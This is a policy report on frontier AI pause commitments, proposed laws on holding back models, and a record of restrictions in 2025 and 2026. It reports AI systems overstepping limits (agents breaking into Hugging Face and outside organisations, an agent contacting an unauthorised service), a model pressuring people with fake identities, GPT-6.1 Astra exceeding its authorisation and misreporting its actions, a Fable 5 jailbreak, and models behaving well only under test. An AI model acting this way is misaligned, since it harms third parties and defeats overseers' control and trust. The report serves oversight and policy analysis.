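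Nearly all the other companies' promises are weaker. METR counted eight policies out of twelve with conditions for halting development, but it checked only whether a condition existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, also rates how firm the commitment is. It scores each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, one of which is whether the company would pause development if it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. A score of 25 per cent means that the company addresses the matter only partly, and 50 per cent means that it has a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency across companies.

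OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had the highest score on halting, 50 per cent, and the other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less. Meta clearly promises to stop development if its mitigations fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

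These scores involve considerable judgement. SaferAI oddly gave xAI's heavily hedged sentence as high a score as OpenAI's promise to halt. It also placed G42 among the lower eight, which is odd because G42's policy requires a pause when its security falls short. SaferAI had helped G42 write that policy. The broad result still seems sound, because even under the best clauses the company decides whether the conditions for a halt exist. Anthropic's 50 per cent is out of date because SaferAI scored version 2.2, not version 3.0.

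### The objection that a careful company will lose the lead

The main argument against a unilateral pause is that it could make the world less safe as well as cost the company money. If the most careful developer stops, a less careful one may build the next, more dangerous model first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one reason he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

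The strength of the objection depends on how long the hold lasts and how far ahead the company is. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models usually trail them by six to twelve months at most. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, and a pause without an end date could use up all of it.

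There is some evidence that a developer can hold a model back briefly without serious financial harm. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay. Investors had other news about the company that day, so the rise doesn't prove that they approved of the delay, but they didn't treat it as a disaster. Amodei believes that other companies copy careful conduct. When Anthropic hires people who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that demand little of a company, but a rival is less likely to copy one that sets it back by months.

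The most direct reply to the objection is to impose the same duty on everyone. If all American developers must stop at the same threshold, none of them gains on another by ignoring it. But a national law can't bind Chinese developers, so the six-to-twelve-month lead also limits how long the United States could delay on its own without losing it. Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. That delay is longer than the lead he describes, and he would try to close the gap with controls on chip exports and, as far as possible, an agreement with China.

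Another reply is that companies could coordinate, agreeing how long to stop and resuming together. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some useful coordination would need government support. He has suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit. Companies would also need to check on one another. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

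The competition objection applies to one developer stopping alone, and is much weaker against a pause that every serious developer joins and inspectors can verify. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on those terms. Apart from competition, Amodei's reasons for continuing are that AI offers great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He promises to stop if he no longer believes this, but Zvi objects that he doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would find out he was wrong. A company could answer this objection with a pause clause that names the evidence that would change its mind, which is more useful than a general promise.

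### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 both companies published proposals for holding back future models. Amodei wants a law, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards for the industry.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives one of the fullest accounts of Amodei's five principles for a frontier AI law. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the alignment, monitoring and security of every new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents. Zvi supports this but doubts that anyone could specify a risk assessment that a determined company couldn't easily game.

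The second principle is compulsory testing for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks, done by government agencies or outside organisations they license. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that these decisions are not arbitrary or secret. The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.

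The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts AI as an aid to research but wants to prevent a loop in which AI builds its successor without people. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models. The company could use the model for safety work during that time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

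Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh describes the combination of compulsory testing and thresholds as close to a licence to train. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He names CAISSI, the federal testing centre, as an agency that could set them, though its $10 million budget would hardly be enough.

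Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies that comply with the federal law liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent (Common Dreams, 2026).

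Anthropic has adopted smaller versions of some of these holds, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

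*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up with development. Anthropic is using some of the time to improve security, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The repairs are good evidence that the time is useful, but they also suggest that the company had been training frontier models on systems with many faults.

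Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even an AI system perfectly aligned with human values if it became far more intelligent than they are. They therefore propose limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become, which would rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with whether people can still monitor what the models do. The standards would allow different technical approaches and apply equally to every company. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and it wants every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

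This is structured as an if-then commitment, but most of its terms are unspecified. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI concedes that perplexity, the proposed measure, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they are based on its internal code. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

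The proposals could be combined. Amodei has praised perplexity as a step toward a common measure of capability, and both companies want developers to prove that safety has improved before models pass certain thresholds. But OpenAI would rely on an agreement among competitors, and nothing in the agreement as described would bind a company that left it. Amodei's version is therefore much more useful to someone drafting a law.

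### An automatic wait and a hold after a discovery

Most of the holds in company frameworks apply only after someone has tested the model, concluded that it has a dangerous capability or that nobody can rule one out, and found the safeguards inadequate. Amodei's 60-to-90-day period would instead begin whenever a company finished a significantly more capable model, even if every test suggested it was harmless.

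An automatic wait doesn't reward a company for testing badly, because it applies whatever the tests show. The company can plan for it, and competitors subject to the same law face the same delay. It also gives evaluators time before the model starts to influence its successor. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 would fit into Anthropic's 14-day wait, though with little time left to act on the results. A randomised trial with novices in a laboratory would take more than 90 days.

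The disadvantage of a fixed wait is that its length does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A harmless model would have to wait as long as a dangerous one, and if the agency did nothing, the developer could put a dangerous model to work on its successor on day 61 or 91. A fixed wait is therefore a poor substitute for safeguards, but it is more useful as a guaranteed testing period. If the results were bad, the wait would become a hold with no fixed end.

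A developer could also try to avoid triggering the wait. The phrase "significantly more capable" is open to dispute, and a developer could present one large improvement as several small ones. It could also keep training a model indefinitely and use intermediate versions for research without declaring the model finished. The rule should therefore cover any version that staff or agents use for research, and require a comparison with the last version that completed the wait.

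The wait would restrict companies more as AI development accelerated, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. If a company finishes a much better model every 180 days and must wait 60 days before using each one in capabilities research, it can use each model for 120 days before the next one arrives. If AI speeds up research until a new model arrives every 60 days, each wait ends just as the next model is ready. This matters because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

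A company that holds back a new model can continue its research with the previous one, which limits how much the wait slows its progress. If the new model would make researchers 20 per cent faster, they would do 50 days' worth of new-model work during a 60-day wait, and so lose only ten days. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI-driven research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

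These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI research will accelerate, but the reason for the small effect is convincing. Waits of this length would not provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly argues that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Even a 126-day wait would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead over Chinese developers if they did not wait as well. A longer wait would reduce the risk from self-improvement more but make the competition problem worse.

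The wait also leaves most of the other dangers in place. A thief could steal the model during the 60 days, and an agent doing permitted safety work could escape. A law should therefore require both an automatic wait before a model helps to build its successor and, when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, holds to guard against theft, misuse and escape.

### Who may lift a hold, and on what evidence

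A hold needs a condition for ending it, and most companies leave this vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision on matters such as a pause, or who can veto it. The holds of 2025 and 2026 and the proposals for future ones differ widely:

| Hold | When it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | When safeguards meet the Critical standard | OpenAI's leadership |
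| Anthropic's pause on general release | When its classifiers against misuse improve | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | In January 2027 at the earliest, if it is satisfied with its safety and security progress | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day research wait | After 14 days | Nobody; it ends automatically |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended | A qualified agency may extend it |
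| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | When the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate | Not specified |

The condition on Anthropic's release pause, as reported by Parekh, illustrates the problem, because a filter that lets through one harmful request in 20 has improved if it lets through one in 21. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI examined set a measurable standard for filters, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for attempts to get past them. A rule should state the required result before the hold begins, since a company that has already lost two months of sales will be tempted to accept whatever result its filters achieve.

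The evidence for lifting a hold should match the reason for it. If the company stopped because its filters were weak, skilled outsiders should attack the improved filters for an agreed number of hours. If the danger was theft, an independent security team should check the defences against the kind of attacker the rule names. If the model escaped, the company should explain how it happened, close the route, and show that the model fails to get out when testers encourage it to try. A good result on one of these tests doesn't address the other risks, so better filters don't justify resuming training on computers that a foreign intelligence service can break into.

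A regulator could also lift a hold in stages, giving access first to testers, then to a few staff in a contained environment, then to approved customers, and finally to the public. Each stage would produce evidence for the next while limiting how many people a mistake could affect. Permission should cover only a specific version of the model with specific tools, because further training or better software could bring back the danger that caused the hold.

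A public agency should decide when a hold ends, and the developer should be able to appeal. The developer knows the model best and should prepare the evidence, but it loses money every day that the hold continues, so it should not have the final say. An embedded evaluator could check the evidence, but one chosen by the developer shouldn't have the power to end the hold either.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that this would work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose, so companies could carry on dangerously with an official "stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This criticism is strongest for loss of control, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. It is weaker when the hold concerns a known flaw in a filter or a network, which testers can check fairly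 directly. An agency that cannot judge the evidence should leave the hold in place, and legislators should expect some holds for loss of control to last a long time.

The law also needs a rule for when the agency doesn't answer. Amodei's waiting period would end by default, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the date. A hold that follows a discovery would be safer if it continued until the agency accepted the evidence. The agency should then have perhaps 30 days to accept the evidence or explain what is missing, so that delays don't keep a repaired model off the market indefinitely.

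## Cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a discovery led to restrictions

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government responded at least ten times to a discovery about a frontier model by adding safeguards, limiting access or stopping work. The companies announced most of these decisions themselves, so the record probably leaves out discoveries they handled quietly or ignored. It is still the best evidence on how developers behave when they find a danger. Written rules forced someone to stop in only a few of these cases.

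### Stronger safeguards, but no delay

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied to the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. Its earlier models had used the tier below, which guards against opportunistic attempts to steal model weights. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need ASL-3, but its policy required the higher tier unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it had not established this for Opus 4.

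Anthropic made this decision alone and set no date for ending the protections. Users lost a narrow class of answers about chemical and biological weapons, and the release went ahead. The written rule worked, but this was not a hard test of it, because the safeguards were ready at launch and Anthropic did not have to announce that it was holding back a finished model.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it classed ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and take actions for a user, as High for biological risk. It was the first OpenAI product to be classed that way, according to Fortune (2025). The agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, so a sudden jump in scores does not explain the decision. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm,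 and described the classification as a precaution. Under the Preparedness Framework, the classification required matching safeguards, which OpenAI had been preparing since at least June, when it announced that its models were approaching the threshold.

The two companies reached the same result, but Anthropic's policy required it to act on its uncertainty, whereas OpenAI presented the same caution as a choice. A less careful company with OpenAI's evidence might have decided that the agent was below the threshold and released it with weaker protections.

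### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected partners instead, as eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports. The partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing, were mainly companies that maintain critical infrastructure. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

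Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the company could have released the model widely without breaking any stated limit. It restricted the model on its own judgement and published no condition for ending the restriction. The public waited about two months for a model of the same class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong filters on cybersecurity requests. On the same day it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners.

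This restricted access much more than Anthropic's written rule had for Opus 4. Companies can evidently be careful without a rule, at least when they expect a public outcry otherwise. A competitor with an equally capable model and no cyber threshold would have been free to release it without such limits.

### The government restrictions of June 2026

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 came out. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and also covered Anthropic's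 foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The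 second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

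Anthropic also disputed the facts. It found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic was right, the order removed a model from the market for a capability that other models still on sale also had. The government's concern was still understandable, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and an official who saw the filters fail on a minor task could not be sure they would work on a serious one.

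The restriction ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, tested it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to report malicious activity to the government, to search for and fix security problems on its own initiative, and to contribute to standards for later models.

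These terms emerged from negotiation. The original letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore had to work out what to fix from a verbal account and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. An emergency order would be much easier to comply with if it had to state the finding behind it and the condition for lifting the restriction.

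A law could also specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were sound. Governments could use such a scale to set the threshold, but the companies whose models could be restricted should not be the only ones to design it.

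### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Later that month, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

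OpenAI's own rule would have allowed a wider release because the company had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell short of the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI still complied and released the model to only about 20 partners on 26 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

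CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after its limited release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. That description is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

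It is also unclear whether the government had approved anything. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official cited an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. Under the order, federal agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other partners (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to determine which models qualified.

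The executive order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them, so OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. However, the order leaves the government free to use its powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used such powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI had just seen this happen, so it had good reason to agree.

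The restrictions divided the president's supporters. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned that limiting access to the most advanced American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race. Several news outlets attributed the quick reversal on Fable 5 to such criticism, although the government did not give that explanation.

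### The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created with OpenAI and other laboratories. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

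OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each research workload to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place, and was still holding some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

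OpenAI did not attribute these stops to any clause in its Preparedness Framework. Sol had not reached the Critical level at which the framework calls for a halt, and the framework had no trigger for an incident. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to restart. It restricted research systems, not the public version of Sol, because it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. That belief rests on tests OpenAI ran afterwards.

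The monitoring OpenAI introduced is likely to outlast the pauses. It uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and the company now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Mythos model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

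Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down. On 31 August, however, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and was pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, because a company can stop some kinds of training without slowing its next release. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the word "pause" unless the company specifies which work has stopped.

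OpenAI announced a second and apparently wider pause in late September. An agent in a training run had contacted an outside service it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it set no standard by which others could judge whether they were sufficient.

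### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra on the night of 6 August. It published the finding the next day and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and recommended security controls for outside testers who ran the riskier evaluations.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required this response. Astra is therefore the clearest case in which a company's written capability threshold led it to stop work. But the effect of the finding is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's two-week pause after the incident also covered some of Astra's training. At a briefing on 18 August, OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were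 both a response to the break-in and part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

It is also difficult to tell whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. OpenAI promises in the framework to halt further development at the Critical level if the safeguards are not ready, but it let some Astra training and evaluations continue. That would be consistent with the promise if the continuing work already met the Critical standard, as the company claimed. But OpenAI had written the requirements only in the preceding weeks, and it decided itself which workloads met them. An inspector would have needed both the requirements and a list of the workloads to check the company's claim.

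OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra early that month, about four weeks after the first finding. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. New models in this class would have to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use them, a requirement the company describes as blocking. This is a stronger rule than a promise to monitor a model already in use, although OpenAI designs and marks the evaluation itself.

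### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users.

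OpenAI has not published where that bar lies. The problem was the model's behavior rather than its capability, so a rule based only on capability thresholds would not have stopped the release. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that GPT-6.1 had improved in one respect, as it was less inclined to avoid tasks. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. A developer can't assume that a good result on one version will carry over to the next.

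OpenAI gave no new release date for GPT-6.1. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, around the middle of November, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new model. Because the decision did OpenAI little harm, it is hard to know what the company would do if a model failed the same tests and no replacement was close.

### What set off the stops, and who could check them

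Capability findings mostly led companies to add safeguards or narrow access, while the broad stops in training followed incidents. This is because a company can see a capability developing over several models and prepare for it, as OpenAI did for biology in 2025. An incident shows that controls have already failed, often in systems the company uses for all its research, so it has to stop before finding out why. A law that relied only on capability thresholds would probably not have covered most of the training pauses of 2026.

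A company's written threshold governed the Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra cases, three of the ten. The government's order against Anthropic rested on a law that Congress had written for exports, and its request to OpenAI had no legal basis. In the other five cases the companies used their own discretion, which let them respond to dangers that weren't written into any policy, including a deceptive model and a break-in during a test. It also meant that nobody outside the company could say in advance when a restriction was due or what would end it.

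None of the restrictions with a known end lasted much longer than two months. Fortune (2026) noted in June that two leading models had been held back within a month, but both were generally available by 9 July. A developer can probably pause for a few weeks without falling behind competitors, so these cases offer almost no evidence about how a company would respond to a finding that called for a year-long pause.

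Outsiders could check the restrictions on public access most easily, because customers noticed when a model disappeared, but they could check the reasons much less easily. The government did not publish the letter containing its order against Anthropic, and at first the public knew of it mainly through the company's statement. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), however, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. CAISI's tests gave some independent support for the decision to restore Fable 5, but it was Anthropic that reported their favourable result.

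Pauses inside a company are even harder to verify. METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, which is more scrutiny than most companies have allowed after a failure, but an investigation of past behaviour does not establish that training has stopped. OpenAI announced that "a significant number" of Astra workloads remained paused but did not give the total, so the paused share could have been a tenth of the work or nearly all of it.

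A law could fix this without much burden. It could require a developer that announces a pause, or is obliged to pause, to give the regulator a list of the affected workloads, with the reason for each stop and the date and approval for each restart. The regulator could compare the list with records of how much computing power the company used, because stopping a large training run leaves thousands of chips idle or doing other work. The developer would not have to publish any of this, and the regulator could confirm the pause without revealing how the models work.

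| Case | What the finding was | Which rule applied | Who decided | What the restriction covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4**, May 2025 | Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below its weapons threshold | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Answers about chemical and biological weapons; access to the weights | No fixed end; no announced delay to release |
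| **ChatGPT agent**, July 2025 | Possible help to novices with biological weapons, without definitive evidence | Preparedness Framework, High level | OpenAI | Dangerous biological and chemical help | No fixed end; no announced delay to release |
| **Claude Mythos Preview**, April 2026 | Strong ability to find and exploit software flaws | No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | All access except for selected partners | About two months until the public got a model of the same class |
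| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5**, June 2026 | A jailbreak of Fable 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | US Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals; in practice, all access | 18 days; 14 for Mythos 5's trusted partners |
| **GPT-5.6**, June 2026 | Cyber capability similar to that of Mythos | None; a voluntary request | The White House asked and OpenAI agreed | All access except for about 20 partners | 13 days |
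| **Hugging Face break-in**, July 2026 | OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a test | No incident trigger in OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Model use on research computers; reinforcement learning | Two weeks for models intended for release; until 28 August for the largest run |
| **Anthropic's test incidents**, disclosed from July 2026 | Claude models breached outside organisations during tests | No published trigger cited | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
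| **GPT-6 Astra**, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability, then confirmed it | Preparedness Framework, Critical level | OpenAI | Internal work below the new security standard; later, advanced cyber features | About four weeks until release; no fixed end for the cyber limits |
| **OpenAI's second pause**, September 2026 | An agent in training contacted an outside service without permission | No published trigger cited | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards; no date given |
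| **GPT-6.1 Astra**, September 2026 | The model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its actions | An unpublished internal standard | OpenAI | Public release | No new date; a successor came out around mid-November |

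## What the laws in force require after a discovery

American law does not directly require a developer to add safeguards or stop work because it has found a dangerous capability in its model. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so its duties after a discovery depend on what it has promised. In the European Union, developers must reduce the risk whatever they have promised, and a public authority can take a model off the market.

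No British or Chinese law in force appears to require safeguards when a developer discovers a dangerous capability. The UK's AISI tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with systemic risk. The European AI Office can add models to this group even if they fall below the Act's compute threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A developer that finds its model can shut down a hospital's network must therefore reduce that risk, even if its own policy doesn't cover such attacks.

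The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for deciding. Under its fourth commitment (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, judge the model against them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with its development, release or use. The criteria must draw on the company's risk tiers and leave a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risk and, where necessary, restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

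This is the closest any law in force comes to a complete trigger rule, and it covers development and internal use as well as release. Its main weakness is that the developer defines the tiers, chooses the acceptance criteria and decides whether the model meets them, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

A developer would at least have trouble reaching that result through careless testing. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects signatories to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also need outside evaluators, although CSIS notes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers that cannot find suitable experts.

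According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they place it on the market. Discovering a capability does not itself set a reporting deadline, so the AI Office might first hear of it months after the developer found it. The developer does not have to wait for the office's approval before releasing the model. Once harm has occurred, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

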